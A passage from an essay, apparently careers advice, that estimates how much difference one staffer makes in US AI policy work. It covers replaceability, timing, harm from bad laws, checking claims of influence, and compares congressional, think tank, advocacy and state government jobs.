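80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains the replacement effect using the example of a surgeon who performs 100 lifesaving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job, the first has saved far fewer than 100 extra lives. 80,000 Hours had sometimes implied that the effect of taking such a job was close to zero, and it apologized because this may have put people off useful work. The argument shows that a person's effect is smaller than it looks, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate how much smaller.

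The assumed difference of 20 percent could arise like this:

| What the office would have done otherwise | Chance | Difference the recruit makes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the post empty | 10% | 100% | 10 points |
| Hired a generalist | 30% | 30% | 9 points |
| Hired another AI specialist | 60% | 2% | 1 point |

Half of the total comes from the one-in-ten chance that the post would have stayed empty. In an office with plenty of good applicants, there might be a 90 percent chance that another specialist would have filled the post and a 10 percent chance that a generalist would have. The difference would then be about 5 percent, and the estimate would fall from $0.7 million to about $0.17 million.

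The next candidate for the job would do much the same when other people have already settled the important questions. If the committee chair already wants to double CAISI's budget, almost any competent staffer can put the new figure in the bill. Knowing a lot about AI won't help much if party leaders have decided how their members will vote.

One person makes more difference when an office has to answer a technical question and nobody else is likely to check the answer. Nearly every aide who covers AI also covers other subjects. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that in-house expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget agencies had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. Transformer describes lobbyists, companies and outside groups supplying the missing expertise. Without an aide who understands AI, an office may accept the threshold that a company's lobbyist suggests.

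Even if few people in Congress know much about AI, many of the applicants for a particular job may. An advertised AI fellowship attracts people who know about AI and worry about it, so the runner-up will probably be similar to the person hired. A recruit may make more difference in an ordinary technology job at an office that wasn't looking for an AI specialist. 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. Asking who had the job before can also help.

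The difference a recruit makes also depends on what the runner-up does next. If the runner-up takes another AI policy job, they may do nearly as much good there, so the recruit has in effect added a person to the field. If the runner-up goes to a law firm instead, the recruit has added only the difference between how well the two of them would do the job.

### If the main decisions come soon

The calculation so far gives a success in ten years the same value as one next year. Many people who worry about AI expect the most important decisions much sooner than ten years from now. Suppose the number of decisions still to be made halves every five years. Someone who needs ten years to reach a committee post will arrive with a quarter of them left, which cuts the estimate from $0.7 million to $0.18 million. If the number halves every 15 years instead, 63 percent will be left and the estimate is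 $0.44 million. If all the decisions come within five years, the estimate is zero.

A less powerful job can then be the better choice if it takes less time to reach. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong performer in Congress can go from intern to an influential role in two to three years. If half the decisions come in the first five years, 71 percent of them will be left after two and a half years. The quicker job would need only about 35 percent of the committee post's influence to be worth as much.

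Even two and a half years could be too long. The sponsors of the current frontier AI bills will probably reintroduce them in 2027, when someone who starts as an intern in January may still be answering phones. An engineer who can start as a legislative assistant has a much better chance of working on those bills.

Two arguments favor starting anyway. Paul Light's study for the Brookings Institution, cited by 80,000 Hours, found that most of the government's greatest achievements took many laws over a long period. AI policy may also need years of correction after the first big law. 80,000 Hours also thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. This second argument is the stronger one for anyone who expects AI to advance quickly, because Light's examples involve problems the government had decades to address.

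### When the work does harm

The calculation assumes that a harmful move does as much damage as a good one does good. It may do more, because a bad law is hard to reverse. If each harmful move does three times as much damage, the estimate falls from $0.7 million to $0.4 million. It reaches zero if each does a little under six times as much.

The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its export limits on AI chips within about a year, after Nvidia designed a chip to stay under them. If Congress puts a threshold in a statute, only another law can change it, unless the statute lets an agency adjust it. An aide who isn't sure what the threshold should be can do a lot of good by drafting a provision that lets an agency change it.

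Another risk is tying AI safety to one party. An aide to a Democrat might help introduce a strong testing bill with a speech that blames Republicans for the danger. The Democrat's office would count the bill as a success, but a Republican aide who had spent a year on a similar proposal might then find that no Republican would sponsor it. The first aide may never notice this harm because it falls on someone else's work. Nearly all jobs in Congress are partisan, so this risk is hard to avoid completely, but finding a cosponsor from the other party before announcing the bill should reduce it.

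A weak law can also give false reassurance. Suppose Congress requires companies to publish safety tests, but nobody checks whether the tests would detect a dangerous model. Members could tell voters they had dealt with AI, and a better bill would become harder to pass. The people who wrote the first law would have little reason to point out the gap.

The replacement effect reduces responsibility for harm as well as credit for good, since the next candidate might have made the same mistake. 80,000 Hours advises against using this as an excuse. Under many moral theories, it is wrong to harm people even if someone else would have harmed them anyway, and harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation.

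An aide who knows far more about AI than the rest of the office has the best chance of doing something the next candidate wouldn't have done, but colleagues are less likely to catch that aide's mistakes. An outside expert who disagrees with the aide can help catch those mistakes, where the office's confidentiality rules allow it.

### Checking a claim of influence afterwards

A staffer who claims to have moved $100 million can test that claim more easily if, before the decision, they wrote a dated note predicting what would happen if they did nothing. Without such a note, they can very easily decide later that the program would have failed if they hadn't acted.

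Dated drafts show when a proposal first appeared and who sent it. For a budget, much of this record is public. If the president requested no increase, the Senate committee proposed none, and the House committee added $100 million that stayed in the final law, the increase probably came from the House committee. That wouldn't show that the staffer caused it, because the chair may have wanted the money all along. If the president had already requested the $100 million, the staffer's claim would look much weaker.

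The next step is to compare the program with similar ones. If it gained $100 million while comparable programs gained $70 million on average, only $30 million is left to explain. A bill's sponsor could be compared with members of the same party and committee whose aides did not work on AI. If several of them introduced similar bills that month, a news event or a lobbying campaign may be the real cause.

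Accounts from people with nothing to gain are useful too. An agency budget officer who has since retired, or a staffer from the other party, can explain why the figure changed. The interviewer should ask them about this before mentioning the person claiming credit. Staffers checking their own record should first list everyone else who contributed and estimate those people's shares. Chicago Booth Review reports that people in the MBA study claimed less for themselves after doing this.

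Even if a claim passes all these checks, someone else in the same job might have achieved the same result. The best evidence that the person made a difference is a record showing that the staffer proposed the increase, colleagues or the chair objected, and the staffer persuaded them. Few offices keep such records, and staff can rarely publish them.

### Think tanks, advocacy and state government

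The same steps work for other policy jobs. All the inputs below are assumptions. The last column uses the same assumption as before, that half of the remaining decisions about AI are made in each five-year period.

| Job | Value of a success | Chance of one | Difference | Harm | Estimate | Years to reach | Estimate allowing for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations committee | $50 million | 10% | 20% | 15% | $0.7 million | 10 | $0.18 million |
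| Think tank | $50 million | 5% | 30% | 10% | $0.6 million | 3 | $0.40 million |
| Advocacy group | $50 million | 5% | 20% | 20% | $0.3 million | 3 | $0.20 million |
| State government | $15 million | 30% | 30% | 15% | $0.95 million | 2 | $0.72 million |

Think tank researchers can choose AI as their subject and publish sooner than most aides can influence a law, but they struggle to get anyone to act on their work. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, said that if think tanks were judged by whether governments adopt their policies, "most would probably fail most of the time." One speaker quoted in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* said their think tank used its reports mainly as a reason to meet policymakers. The research behind the 2022 chip controls became policy after several of the researchers had moved into the White House, so some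 of a think tank's value depends on people later taking government jobs.

Advocacy groups have the same difficulty and usually a clearer political identity, so the assumed harm is higher. 80,000 Hours thinks persistent advocacy can matter a lot when a policy would help many people slightly and no organized group has much reason to push for it. AI safety fits that description fairly well. But in the experiments with state legislators, professional lobbyists' briefings had no detectable effect, so 5 percent may be too high for an ordinary campaigner.

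State jobs do surprisingly well. In many states, a single party controls the legislature, so fewer people can block a bill. State offices have small staffs with less technical knowledge, so the person hired instead would be less likely to know much about AI, and fewer people compete for the jobs. California's 2025 law protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies and requires the largest developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes. New York enacted its own transparency rules in January 2026. Large companies often follow a big state's rules nationwide, so a success in California could be worth far more than the assumed $15 million, while one in a small state with no AI companies could be worth much less.

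Congress could override the states. A 50% chance of that would halve the state estimate to $0.36 million, slightly below the think tank's. Differences this small mean little when every input is a guess, so the offers someone has should count for more than the ranking. A good job with a California legislator who already works on AI is probably better than an internship in Washington. An engineer with an offer from a Senate committee can skip most of the ten years that lower the estimate for the federal route.
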